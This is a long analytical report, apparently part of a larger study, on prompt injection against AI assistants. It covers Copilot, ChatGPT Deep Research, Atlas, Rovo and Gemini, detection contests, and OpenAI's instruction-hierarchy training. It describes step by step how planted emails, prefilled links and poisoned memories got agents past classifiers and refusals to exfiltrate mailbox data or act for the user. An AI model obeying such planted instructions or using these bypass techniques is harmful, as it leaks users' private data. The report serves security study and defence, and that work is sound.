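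VentureBeat reports that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during Capsule's tests, but the data still leaked. An account on longform.social agrees. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* specifies that the built-in prompt shield flagged the anomaly but did not block the resulting action. These accounts probably all rely on Capsule's own tests, so they don't independently confirm each other. Capsule also had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells software that checks what agents are about to do and announced its first funding on the day of the disclosure. However, Microsoft's patch supports Capsule's claim that the data leaked.

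None of the three accounts explains why the warning had no effect. An outside observer would see the same result if Prompt Shields was set to annotate the attack without blocking it, or if the warning arrived after the agent had sent the email.

If the accounts are right, the classifier recognised the attack, but the surrounding software then failed to stop it. The case is therefore weak evidence that classifiers can't tell an injection from an ordinary enquiry, though people sometimes cite it for that. It is better evidence that a detection rate measured in a laboratory overstates the protection in a product, because developers must also make the product act on what the classifier detects. A separate system that watches for confidential data leaving the company raised no alarm, because the agent sent the records through Outlook, which it had permission to use.

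In a similar, earlier case in July 2025, the security firm Zenity Labs built a replica of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, and emailed it a prompt injection. The replica replied with customer data. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the report sobering, though its writer is instinctively suspicious of security researchers. An agent that answers emails from strangers always has a way to send data out, because its replies go to whoever wrote to it.

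Security vendors disagree about the remedy. Capsule adds another model-level defence, using small language models to judge each action before the agent takes it. Elia Zaitsev, the chief technology officer of the security firm CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat that analysing intent "cannot always work" and that it is better to observe what an agent does. VentureBeat also suggests a simpler measure, letting such agents send email only to addresses inside the company. That rule would have stopped Capsule's leak however the comment was worded, but it would also prevent agents from replying to customers by email.

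### What a classifier does catch

The leaks can't show how often a classifier works. LLMail-Inject, a public contest with cash prizes that ran in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, comes closer to showing this. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), which several people from Microsoft co-wrote, describes the results.

The organisers built a simulated email assistant and invited people to attack it. Each contestant wrote an email meant to make the assistant send an email to a given address. In the easier tasks, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten messages. In the harder ones, the user asked a question and the software retrieved the ten most relevant messages, so the contestant's email also had to be relevant enough to be retrieved. In the last task, the contestant had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in someone else's email and send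 it out, which is very close to what the stranger wants from Dana's mailbox.

Contestants knew which defence they faced and learned after each attempt how far it had got, but they couldn't see the assistant's answer. There was no penalty for failed attempts. 839 people made 461,640 attempts, using 208,095 distinct texts. In July 2025, Microsoft reported over 370,000 prompts, which matches the number of attempts in the first round alone.

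The defences included a production version of Prompt Shields, Spotlighting, and two other detectors. One, TaskTracker, compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails for signs that it has drifted from the user's task. The other, a judge, was a general-purpose language model that the organisers had instructed to look for injections. Some contestants had to beat all of these defences at once.

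| Defence | Working attacks caught, first round | Working attacks caught, second round | Teams that beat it on the profit-forecast task | Average attempts before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60–68% | 43–49% | 60% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 76–95% | 90–99.8% | 44% | 159 |
| Language-model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 32% | 506 |
| Spotlighting | – | – | 53% | – |
| All together | 99.8% | – | 17% | – |

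The shares of attacks caught come from a later test, in which the organisers reran the detectors on every submission that had made the assistant send an email. The ranges cover different versions of a detector, and the 99.8% is for the detectors without Spotlighting. The figures for teams come from the first round, against GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model with instruction-hierarchy training.

Prompt Shields did worst on every measure. The organisers had set it so that it flagged none of the ordinary emails they had made up for the test. A more sensitive setting would have caught more attacks, but it would also have held back more of Dana's real mail. Abdelnabi and colleagues explain the poor result much as Ravia explains EchoLeak. Real emails usually contain instructions, and an attack can look just like them. Ravia had broken Microsoft's classifier and some of the contest's organisers worked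 for Microsoft, so their agreement makes the explanation more convincing. The explanation also fits the success of the judge, which costs much more to run but could consider what the sender was asking for and whom they were addressing.

Even so, the detectors blocked most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the first round of the contest. About 3,000 submissions succeeded completely, while another 21,400 made the assistant send exactly the right email but failed because a detector had flagged them. The assistant sent an email in response to about 19% of the submissions that the detectors flagged, but only 4% of those they missed. Some of the missed submissions were probably just weak attempts, but the pattern suggests that wording bland enough to pass a detector is often too bland to make the model comply. A classifier may therefore reduce the success rate even among attacks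 it fails to detect.

The bottom row of the table shows that the combined detectors caught 99.8% of working attacks, yet one team in six beat the full set of defences, because a team could keep trying until something worked. The number of attempts varied hugely between teams, which the average doesn't show. But even 506 attempts, the average against the judge, would mainly deter an attacker who has to write each email by hand, and would be much less of a deterrent to one using software of the kind that Cato used.

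The organisers strengthened the defences for the second round, and no submission beat the complete set on GPT-4o-mini. This is the best result for layered detection in the public record, but the second round was shorter and used only the two summarising tasks. The organisers also changed so many things at once that they can't tell which changes were responsible. Even after an update, Prompt Shields caught a smaller share of attacks in the second round than in the first, probably because the contestants had become better at writing them.

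Malicious emails that a classifier misses are less dangerous with newer models. When the team replayed attacks from the contest, the attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o and 23% of the time on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. The team also had an AI model write 500 new attacks from a list of the contestants' techniques. These worked 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% of the time on GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the new attacks after they failed, so an attacker who kept revising them would probably do better.

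### Does the layered defence hold?

Microsoft expects some injections to get past the classifier, and EchoLeak, ReLeak and the contest show that some do. It also says that the remaining layers will keep those injections from harming customers' security, but the Copilot cases are evidence against this. EchoLeak is the weaker evidence, because Microsoft had fixed it before July 2025 and may have written its account with its lessons in mind. ReLeak came more than a year later, and in each of its three chains the injection succeeded and the data reached an outside server. Microsoft's claim was therefore false as of the summer of 2026, when a skilled attacker could still get data out of Copilot.

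In Microsoft's defense, only researchers are known to have got through, and the company closed the routes before anyone published them. Only attacks that beat every layer get a name. Reprompt, for example, bypassed Copilot's built-in mechanisms, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt*, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* covers another, CoSnitch. The leaks therefore show that all the layers can fail together, but not how often they do.

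The combined layers also become much weaker once an attacker finds a gap in the fixed rules. Suppose that a classifier misses 40% of working attacks, and that fixed rules close 99 of every 100 routes by which data could leave. An attacker who picks a route at random gets through 0.4% of the time. Once someone has found the open route, only the classifier can stop attacks that use it, so they get through 40% of the time until the vendor closes the route. EchoLeak's route was open for months after Microsoft learned of it, as were two of ReLeak's.

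Another approach is to limit what an outsider's email can affect. Ravia calls EchoLeak a "scope violation" because a message from outside the company got the model to use information from inside it, and he argues that defences should target this directly. Microsoft has been developing a similar defence, FIDES, which applies information-flow control, an established security technique that tracks where data comes from and restricts where it can go. FIDES was still research when Microsoft described it in July 2025.

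Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak, but companies could already use Microsoft's file labels, which can limit what an attacker is able to steal. If Dana's employer had used them to keep Copilot from reading the salary letters, the stranger's email could have passed every layer of defense without exposing her salary, though Dana would have had to look up salaries herself.

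## Did training models to rank instructions by source stop the attacks on ChatGPT?

The training made attacks harder but didn't stop them. OpenAI published its method for teaching models to rank instructions in April 2024. In June 2025, the security company Radware reported that it had used an email to make ChatGPT's research agent send personal details from a mailbox to an outside server. The agent had refused Radware's first attempts, so its defences had some effect. OpenAI's newer models resist many more attacks in tests, but the company doesn't expect training alone to protect its users.

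### How a model learns the ranking

The 2024 proposal put developers' standing instructions in the system message and ranked the model's earlier output between the user's messages and tool output. OpenAI has since given developers a separate rank and kept the system message for itself. An email that an assistant fetches from Dana's mailbox is tool output, so it ranks at the bottom in both versions.

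A model that obeyed only the top rank would be useless, because Dana's requests rank lower. *The Instruction Hierarchy* therefore calls a lower-ranking instruction aligned if it shares the goals of the instructions above it, and misaligned if it opposes them or is unrelated to them. If a developer sets up a bot to sell cars, a customer's request to speak Spanish is aligned, while a request to explain a physics equation is misaligned. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, or refuse if it can't proceed while ignoring them.

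To make examples of aligned instructions, the researchers had a language model write requests with several parts, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, and split each request into its parts. They placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. This teaches the model to combine instructions from different sources when they fit together.

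For misaligned instructions, the researchers instead trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. For web browsing, they started with existing examples of a model answering questions from search results. A second model then planted instructions in those results, and the researchers rewarded it for confusing the first. The original answer remained the correct one. In Dana's case, the correct answer would be the summary the assistant would have written without the stranger's paragraph.

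The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the correct answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it produces its own answers and receives higher rewards for those that better match people's preferences. The paper describes the correct answers in detail but gives little detail on how the team calculated the rewards. In the browsing examples, a model does well by continuing the task as though nothing had happened, so it doesn't learn from them to warn Dana that someone tried to trick it.

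For simplicity, the researchers also treated every instruction found while browsing or using a tool as misaligned. That is reasonable for search results, but it matters for later products because an agent that sets up software has to follow the installation guide it finds. The paper lists this as something to refine.

The results are now mostly of historical interest. The training improved resistance by up to 63%, most of all against attempts to extract the system message. It improved resistance by up to 34% against kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of the training, including injections through tools other than browsing. Describing the ranking in the system message instead of training the model on it worked much less well. The trained model also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks, and the researchers thought it was probably still vulnerable to powerful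 attacks. In July 2024, Rehberger tested the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

### What authority does an email have?

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models ought to behave, sets out the rule that this training should instil. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) lists levels of authority, from OpenAI's own fixed rules down to the user's requests and some default guidelines. The lowest level, "No Authority", covers tool outputs, quoted text, file attachments and images, and the model must treat any instructions in them "as information rather than instructions to follow". The rule is older than the attack on the research agent. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on an earlier edition, quotes it in almost the same words.

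Having no authority is different from having the lowest rank. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write OpenAI's ranking as a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and works down the ranks. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that would satisfy the instructions at rank i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

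Under this ranking, the model follows a lower-ranking instruction whenever it can do so without breaking a higher one. Dana asks for a summary of her mail, and the stranger's paragraph asks the model to send out her salary details too. The model can do both, so a model that applied only this procedure would do both unless a higher-ranking instruction forbade sending out private data. A ranking only settles conflicts, and the stranger's instruction doesn't have to conflict with Dana's. The 2024 training dealt with this by counting unrelated instructions as misaligned, and the Model Spec deals with it by giving instructions in the email no authority.

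The Model Spec allows exceptions, however. A user can delegate authority to a source, sometimes without saying so. For example, if a programmer asks a coding assistant to add a feature, the assistant should normally follow the project's instruction files. The model should use "context, common sense, and careful judgment" to decide what the user has delegated. It should ignore instructions clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask the user about any that could do serious harm. These exceptions make an assistant much more useful, but an attacker may be able to exploit them by planting an instruction that looks like part of the task.

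One example in the October 2025 edition describes almost exactly what Radware had done. A user mentions her social security number and income while asking about a tax credit, and the assistant finds a web page that recommends checking her eligibility at an address containing both numbers. The assistant should look for a better source, because just opening that address could expose the numbers.

OpenAI also states that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested how closely several models followed it on 596 prompts. The reasoning model o3 complied 80% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, and the prompts cover every part of the Model Spec, from honesty to writing style. But the prompts were simple, everyday requests with no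 attacker, and the test didn't cover agents. Models are unlikely to follow the rule about tool outputs more reliably when someone is trying to make them break it.

### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT, launched in February 2025, that spends five to thirty minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and other services to research their own messages and files. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how an email could make this agent act against the mailbox's owner.

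Radware's researchers sent an email that looked like routine correspondence about staff changes but contained instructions for the agent that the user might never see. Another email in the user's mailbox contained an employee's name and address. When the user asked the agent to research the day's emails about a new employee, it read both messages and sent the name and address to a server that stood in for an attacker's. The user didn't click on anything or see anything unusual.

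In EchoLeak, the data left through an image that the victim's browser loaded. In ShadowLeak, the agent opened the web address itself from OpenAI's servers, so Dana's employer couldn't have detected the leak by monitoring its own network. A content security policy wouldn't have helped either, since no page in Dana's browser made the request.

Under the instruction hierarchy, the email should have had no authority, because the agent received it from a tool. OpenAI had also documented a model-level defence before the leak. Its *deep research system card*, a safety report from the launch, says that the company created new training data to make the model less susceptible to prompt injection. Outside testers had tried injections before the launch, according to OpenAI's *deep research*, the web version of the card.

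At first the defence worked. The agent refused a plain instruction to send out personal details, and refused again when the researchers presented it as the user's own request, because it noticed that the story didn't fit. Rewording the instruction didn't get past the defence. Radware eventually found it "relatively easy" to convince the model that the task was legitimate, but harder to make the agent act. The agent flagged the unfamiliar address as suspicious and searched for information about it instead of opening it. When it did try to open the address, the request often failed, which Radware attributed to further, inconsistent restrictions.

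Radware's researchers revised the email repeatedly. They could read parts of the agent's reasoning, which showed them where each attempt had gone wrong. By the final version, the personal details were no longer recognizable when they reached the software that made the request. The attack then worked every time in repeated tests, though Radware doesn't say how many it ran.

OpenAI gives a lower figure. The email attack that OpenAI says worked 50% of the time appears to be ShadowLeak, because the user's request and the wording of the email match those Radware published. Radware used several variants of the email, and the two companies may have tested different ones or different versions of the agent. An attacker could succeed with a couple of emails at either rate, but the difference makes it harder to use ShadowLeak to measure the strength of the training.

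OpenAI hasn't published an analysis of why the hierarchy failed. Radware attributes the attack's success to social engineering. The email claimed that the agent had permission to do what it asked, and made the disclosure look like a normal step in the work. The user's request probably helped, because she had told the agent to check every source that might have information about her new employee, and the email offered one. In the Model Spec's terms, the attacker's message posed as a source to which the user had delegated some authority. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who wrote a text largely by how it sounds, which would also explain the result, although they tested smaller, openly available models.

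### What did OpenAI fix?

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. In early August, Radware found that the attack no longer worked, but OpenAI hadn't told it about a fix. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware published its account later that month.

OpenAI hasn't said what it changed in August. The best clue is its March 2026 post, which uses the email as its main example and then describes Safe Url, a check designed to detect when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The check then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the request and prompts the agent to find another way. OpenAI says the same mechanism covers searches and page visits in Deep Research. It doesn't say that Safe Url was the August fix, but it seems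 more likely that OpenAI fixed the leak mainly by changing how data could leave than by retraining alone. The fix was incomplete, since Radware later got data out again with an attack it called ZombieAgent.

Before the leak, OpenAI had claimed in its February 2025 system card that Deep Research could not visit or construct arbitrary web addresses, and that this would prevent it from putting a secret into one. Four months later, Radware made the agent do just that and observed no limits on where it could send data comparable to the limits on images. OpenAI may have relaxed the rule when it connected the agent to mailboxes, or the rule may have had a gap from the start. Either way, neither the model's training nor the rule in the surrounding software stopped the email. ShadowLeak, like EchoLeak, is therefore evidence against both kinds of defence, and it would be unfair to blame the model alone.

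### Training against an attacker that learns

OpenAI's next major effort was to automate the search for attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack the browser's built-in agent, which can click and type as the user would. OpenAI rewarded the model when an attack worked. Before settling on an attack, the model could try it in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do.

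In one attack the model found, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for help with an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on her behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks of this kind, strengthened the surrounding safeguards, and released the new version to all Atlas users in December 2025.

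Guo and colleagues applied a similar idea to the instruction hierarchy. They wanted to avoid three problems that can spoil this training. A model may break the hierarchy only because the instructions are too complicated to follow. Another model used to judge the answers may make mistakes. And a model can score well by refusing nearly everything.

The training tasks are therefore deliberately easy. One might require the model to include the word "kiwi" in its answer, or to keep a PIN secret. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short computer program that checks whether an answer obeys the high-ranking instruction. During training, an attacking model writes a message for the slot, tests it on the model in training, and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of tries. The model in training then produces several answers to the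 final message. The program scores them, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. The attacks get harder as the model gets better at resisting them.

Some of the tasks instead contain a harmless request that looks forbidden, such as a question about a password that the instructions describe as not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model became slightly more robust, but its helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 77% to 61%.

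They trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, in this way. The table compares it before and after.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness across 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Attacks resisted in OpenAI's own injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Score on CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Assignments in which a human attacker succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Individual human attempts that succeeded | 1.5% | 0.4% |
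| Conversations in which graders preferred it to OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The figures for human attackers are the most useful, because the attackers could revise their messages as Radware did. The 127 paid testers received bonuses for success. They succeeded about a third as often against the trained model as against the original, despite making more attempts per assignment (an average of 52, up from 33). Their success rate fell further, to 7.1%, when a second copy of the model checked the answers. However, the testers attacked the simple tasks used in training, and none of the tasks that Guo and colleagues list involves a mailbox.

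The 100% score is less impressive than it looks because it comes from a fixed set of attacks, similar to those OpenAI had found against Atlas, that can't adapt to the model. When Guo and colleagues trained another attacking model against the finished model, its success rate started low and then climbed steadily, though the additional check slowed the climb. In *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), OpenAI describes the trained model as internal and doesn't say whether the models in ChatGPT received the same training.

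### What OpenAI expects from training

OpenAI's post on IH-Challenge, published on 10 March 2026, presents better training as a way to make models resist planted instructions. Its post on designing agents, published the next day, explains why an agent needs protection even when its model is well trained. The two posts are compatible, but someone who read only the first could be too optimistic about what training can do.

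The second post compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will deceive her, so her employer trains her but also uses software to limit how much she can refund. OpenAI wants to constrain its agents in a similar way, so that a deceived agent can do only limited damage. It looks for combinations of a source, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink, an ability that an attacker could use to do harm. For Dana's assistant, the stranger's email is a source and the ability to open any web address is a sink.

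In this division of labour, training should handle most attacks and the surrounding software should handle the rest. OpenAI says most known attacks already end in a refusal, but it gives no numbers. Its statement deserves some weight because the company can see many attempts that outsiders never hear about, but it can't account for attacks that succeeded without anyone noticing.

In its post on Atlas, OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and says it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The post also says the nature of the attack makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". OpenAI hopes to make attacks more difficult and expensive, and eventually to make an agent as trustworthy as a competent, security-aware colleague. In its March post, OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person, but warns that using one won't always be feasible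 or cost-effective. Even a careful colleague sometimes falls for a scam, so the refund limit would still be needed if an agent met either standard.

The advice to users in the Atlas post supports the same conclusion. OpenAI recommends keeping the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, checking what it asks to confirm, and giving it narrow tasks. A broad request, such as to review all emails and do whatever is necessary, makes it easier for planted text to steer the agent. Dana's request for a summary of fourteen messages is fairly narrow, but the agent still has to read the stranger's message.

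### Does one leak show that the training failed?

Training models to rank instructions by source could not guarantee safety, and OpenAI had not claimed that it could. In its *o3 cua system card*, which covers a version of the browsing agent Operator, OpenAI credited the model with only "some base level of resilience" to prompt injection. The company also relied on confirmations, refusals of risky tasks and a separate monitor.

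The training may have had some effect even though ShadowLeak succeeded, since Radware's plain attempts failed and it needed several rounds of revision to find an email that worked. This is only suggestive, because nobody has published a test of the same emails on the agent without its safety training, and the surrounding software may have caused some of the failures. The experiment with GPT-5-Mini is better evidence because it compares one model before and after training. Human attackers beat the trained version in about 12% of assignments, down from 36%.

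ShadowLeak is also weak evidence about current models. OpenAI had launched Deep Research on an early version of o3, and neither company says which version was running when the attack worked. Neither appears to have published a test of the email on a later model. A retest in ChatGPT itself would be hard to interpret, because Safe Url could stop the data from leaking even if the model followed all of the email's instructions.

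The closest substitute is OpenAI's testing of the GPT-5.6 models, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported in August 2026. OpenAI used an automated attacker it had trained to find injections. Direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, worked about 0.05% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks, which arrive in material returned by a tool, worked 3.77% of the time on Sol and 2.94% on Luna, another model in the family. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments, so they don't measure the chance of a leak from a real mailbox. They also can't be compared directly with ShadowLeak's 50%, which describes one attack that researchers had already refined until it worked.

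The models seem much better at stopping users from overriding developers than at ignoring instructions in a stranger's email, though the tests may not have been equally difficult. Some academic work also concentrates on the upper ranks of the hierarchy. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains models on conflicts between system and user instructions, and describes another recent training set, Hiera-Suite, that focuses on the same conflicts. Dana needs protection from instructions at the bottom of the ranking, where about one attack in 27 still worked on Sol.

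OpenAI could measure how much the training contributed by running Radware's successive emails on the old agent, with and without its safety training, and then on a current model with Safe Url turned off. If the current model ignored all of them, along with new variants written by someone who had studied its reasoning, the case for training would be much stronger. If it still obeyed some, Safe Url would be the main safeguard against these leaks from ChatGPT.

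## What happens when planted text arrives as the user's own words or memory?

When planted text arrives as the user's own words or memory, the model has little basis for rejecting it. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to give emails and web pages no authority, but the model relies on the surrounding software to label the source of each piece of text. If the software labels a stranger's text as the user's, even a model that applies the hierarchy perfectly will follow the stranger's instructions, so better hierarchy training doesn't fix the problem.

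Many assistants accept links that open a chat with a request already filled in, so people can share prompts and automate routine work. Suppose the stranger sends Dana one of these links instead of hiding a paragraph in an email. When she clicks it, her assistant's real website opens, then fills in and submits a request to find her salary letter. The request comes from Dana's logged-in session and carries the user's tag. Under the ranking procedure that Guo and colleagues set out, the model should follow it unless a higher-ranking instruction forbids it.

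Memory can also relabel planted text, though more slowly. A planted instruction on a web page reaches the model correctly labelled as tool output. If the model obeys it once and saves a sentence to memory, that sentence returns in later conversations as a fact about the user. According to Tenable's *HackedGPT*, ChatGPT receives its stored memories along with the system prompt and considers them before each response. The 2024 version of OpenAI's instruction hierarchy put the system message at the top, so a stranger's sentence could move from the bottom of the ranking to near the top. This placement is risky, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained the model to give memories that much authority.

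### One click on a genuine link

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own website, and the prompt in the link ran as if she had typed it. Data kept leaking even if she closed the tab.

Copilot had two safeguards against this. It usually declined to open a web address unless the prompt gave a valid reason. This was apparently a model-level defence, and a pretext got past it. Copilot could also remove sensitive data from an address before opening it, but this safeguard covered only the first request. In Varonis' test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the first request but sent it with the second. Varonis guesses that Microsoft limited the check to improve performance.

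Once the first prompt had run, the attacker's server sent further instructions, each based on what Copilot had already revealed. These instructions came from a website, so they should have had no authority of their own. But the first prompt, which appeared to come from the user, had told Copilot to follow them, so she seemed to have delegated her authority to the site. One mislabelled prompt could extend the user's authority to everything that came after it. Because the later instructions came from the server, nobody could work out what had leaked by reading the link.

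Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). The flaw didn't affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot, though Varonis later found a similar flaw, SearchLeak, in that product. Varonis doesn't explain what the patch changed. It advises vendors to treat the text in a link as untrusted throughout and to keep their safeguards active through repeated and follow-up requests, which would have closed the gap it found.

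Varonis had already reported another flaw in the same product in December 2025. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that an ordinary link now only filled in the prompt, so the user could read it before pressing Enter to send it. But an undocumented setting in the link could still make Copilot send the prompt automatically.

The researchers learned about the setting from Copilot. They asked why a link couldn't run a prompt by itself, and Copilot's explanations grew more detailed until they described the setting and the protections that were supposed to disable it. Its refusals were part of the problem because an attacker could learn the same details from them.

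With the prompt running, Copilot could search any Gmail, calendar or file storage the user had connected, and its web-reading tool could send the results to an outside server. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. Varonis reports no refusal at this stage.

Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-24301, on its servers and published an advisory on 18 August 2026, about eight months after Varonis reported it. In the advisory, Microsoft rates the flaw Critical, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, and lists no known exploitation. It credits three people, including a Microsoft employee, so Varonis may not have been the only one to find the flaw. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated the flaw but doesn't explain how. TechRadar speculates that Microsoft told Copilot to stop explaining its guardrails. That alone would have left the link working for anyone who already knew about the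 setting, so Microsoft probably disabled the setting as well, or instead.

Atlassian's business assistant, Rovo, has much wider access. It can search Atlassian's project-tracking program Jira and document system Confluence, as well as connected services such as Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports that a link could again start a prompt in the victim's session, with no warning or request for confirmation. Nothing marked the session as having started from outside text.

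Atlassian advertises that Rovo enforces each customer's existing access controls and that the company detects prompt injection. The access controls couldn't help, because the request came from an account that was allowed to see the data. It isn't clear whether the detection system detected the attack. Varonis called Rovo's guardrails around untrusted prompts "almost non-existent" and didn't need the repeated request that had worked on Copilot. Rovo's built-in research agent, which can browse arbitrary websites, then sent the data out. The researchers demonstrated this with Confluence pages, Jira tickets and personal data from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*.

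Atlassian fixed the flaw before Varonis presented it in August 2026, but the published accounts don't describe the change. Atlassian told SecurityWeek that such attacks affect AI systems across the industry, compared them to phishing, and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. The comparison is only partly fair, because Atlassian's own software accepted the text in the link as the victim's. She does have to click, as in phishing, but the link leads to Atlassian's genuine site, so the usual advice to look for a suspicious address wouldn't protect her.

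Changing how Rovo handles links wouldn't stop every leak either. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a separate zero-click attack that used Rovo's tool for retrieving web addresses and bypassed the setting that lets a company control Rovo's web search. The attack used ordinary indirect prompt injection, so the planted text didn't have to pass as the user's.

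### Memories written by strangers

Rehberger began testing ChatGPT's memory soon after OpenAI introduced it. In *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a May 2024 post on his blog Embrace The Red, he describes planting instructions in a Google document, an image and a web page. ChatGPT saved false memories from the document and the image, but refused to use its memory tool when it read the web page.

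Rehberger concluded that the defence probably relied on a model's judgement, because he could sometimes get past the refusal by changing the planted text. He had first suspected a fixed rule that blocked tools once outside text had entered the conversation, which would have been a channel-level defence applied to memory instead of outgoing data. The defence still had some effect, since his methods were unreliable and the same attack through the browsing tool had been "super easy" in the past.

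OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" and didn't consider it a security vulnerability. He objected that a stranger who could add or delete a user's memories had breached that user's security, whatever role the model played. He mentions no severity score.

In June 2024 he sent OpenAI a more serious demonstration, which he calls SpAIware. The planted memory was an instruction for ChatGPT to send an outsider everything the user typed and every reply, in all later conversations. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains that the data leaked through an image in the Mac app. OpenAI had known about leaks through images since April 2023 and had added a check to the web version that December. But the check ran inside each app, and OpenAI released the Mac app without it.

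The planted text stopped working in July, which suggests that OpenAI had changed the model or a filter, but Rehberger found a version that still worked. In September OpenAI responded to the more serious report by fixing the Mac app so that images could no longer carry the messages out. The fix blocked that route for leaking data, but a website could still write to ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI had treated as a model problem.

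According to Fox News, OpenAI said that it also addresses new techniques "at the model layer via instruction hierarchy" or with defences in the application. At least for a while, the model-layer defence didn't stop outsiders from accessing ChatGPT's memory. In December 2024, the security company Tenable contacted OpenAI about another way for web content to add or extract memories, by passing instructions to ChatGPT through its search component. OpenAI had not yet deployed a solution when Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* appeared.

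When Rehberger tried the same with Gemini, Google had a safeguard: Gemini generally didn't use sensitive tools, apparently including its memory tool, while processing untrusted text. A document that told it to save something immediately would therefore have failed. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (Embrace The Red, February 2025) describes a document that instead got Gemini to put a condition into its summary. Gemini would save the false memory if the user's next message contained an ordinary reply such as "yes". When the user replied, Gemini treated the reply as consent.

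The instruction gained authority at each step. It started in a document, moved into Gemini's own answer, and took effect when the user spoke. The safeguard checked whether Gemini was processing a stranger's text when it used the tool, but by then Gemini was answering the user, so the safeguard didn't stop it.

The demonstration saved a few absurd facts about the user and sent no data out. Gemini also showed a notice when it saved something, with a link to the saved information, so an attentive user could catch it. Google received Rehberger's report in December 2024, more than a year after learning of the underlying technique. It rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact, although its product team might still fix it. Rehberger accepted that such attacks might be rare but thought the harm to one person could be significant. Google later blocked the technique, and in June 2025 it described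 a system that asks users to confirm certain risky actions.

CoSnitch showed how long a planted memory can last. Besides the flaw in links, Varonis found that a web page could write to Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The summary looked normal. The memory had no expiry date, and it survived changing the password, ending all logged-in sessions and re-enrolling the device. Those standard steps after a break-in shut the intruder out, but an instruction already in memory can keep working without the intruder's access.

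Varonis describes the memory as "persisting forever", which is true only if the user never deletes it in the settings, where few people would think to look. Varonis adds that writing the memory leaves no log entry that security software would flag, so an investigator might not look there either. If Dana's employer discovered the stranger's email a month later and deleted it, any memory the email had already planted would remain.

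These demonstrations affected three vendors over about two years. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how Rehberger also combined a planted memory with data theft in Microsoft 365 Copilot, using the delayed technique he had tried on Gemini. He reported the flaws in 2025, and Microsoft has since patched them. Microsoft has also found companies using prefilled links to plant recommendations of themselves in assistants' memory.

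### Is the model to blame?

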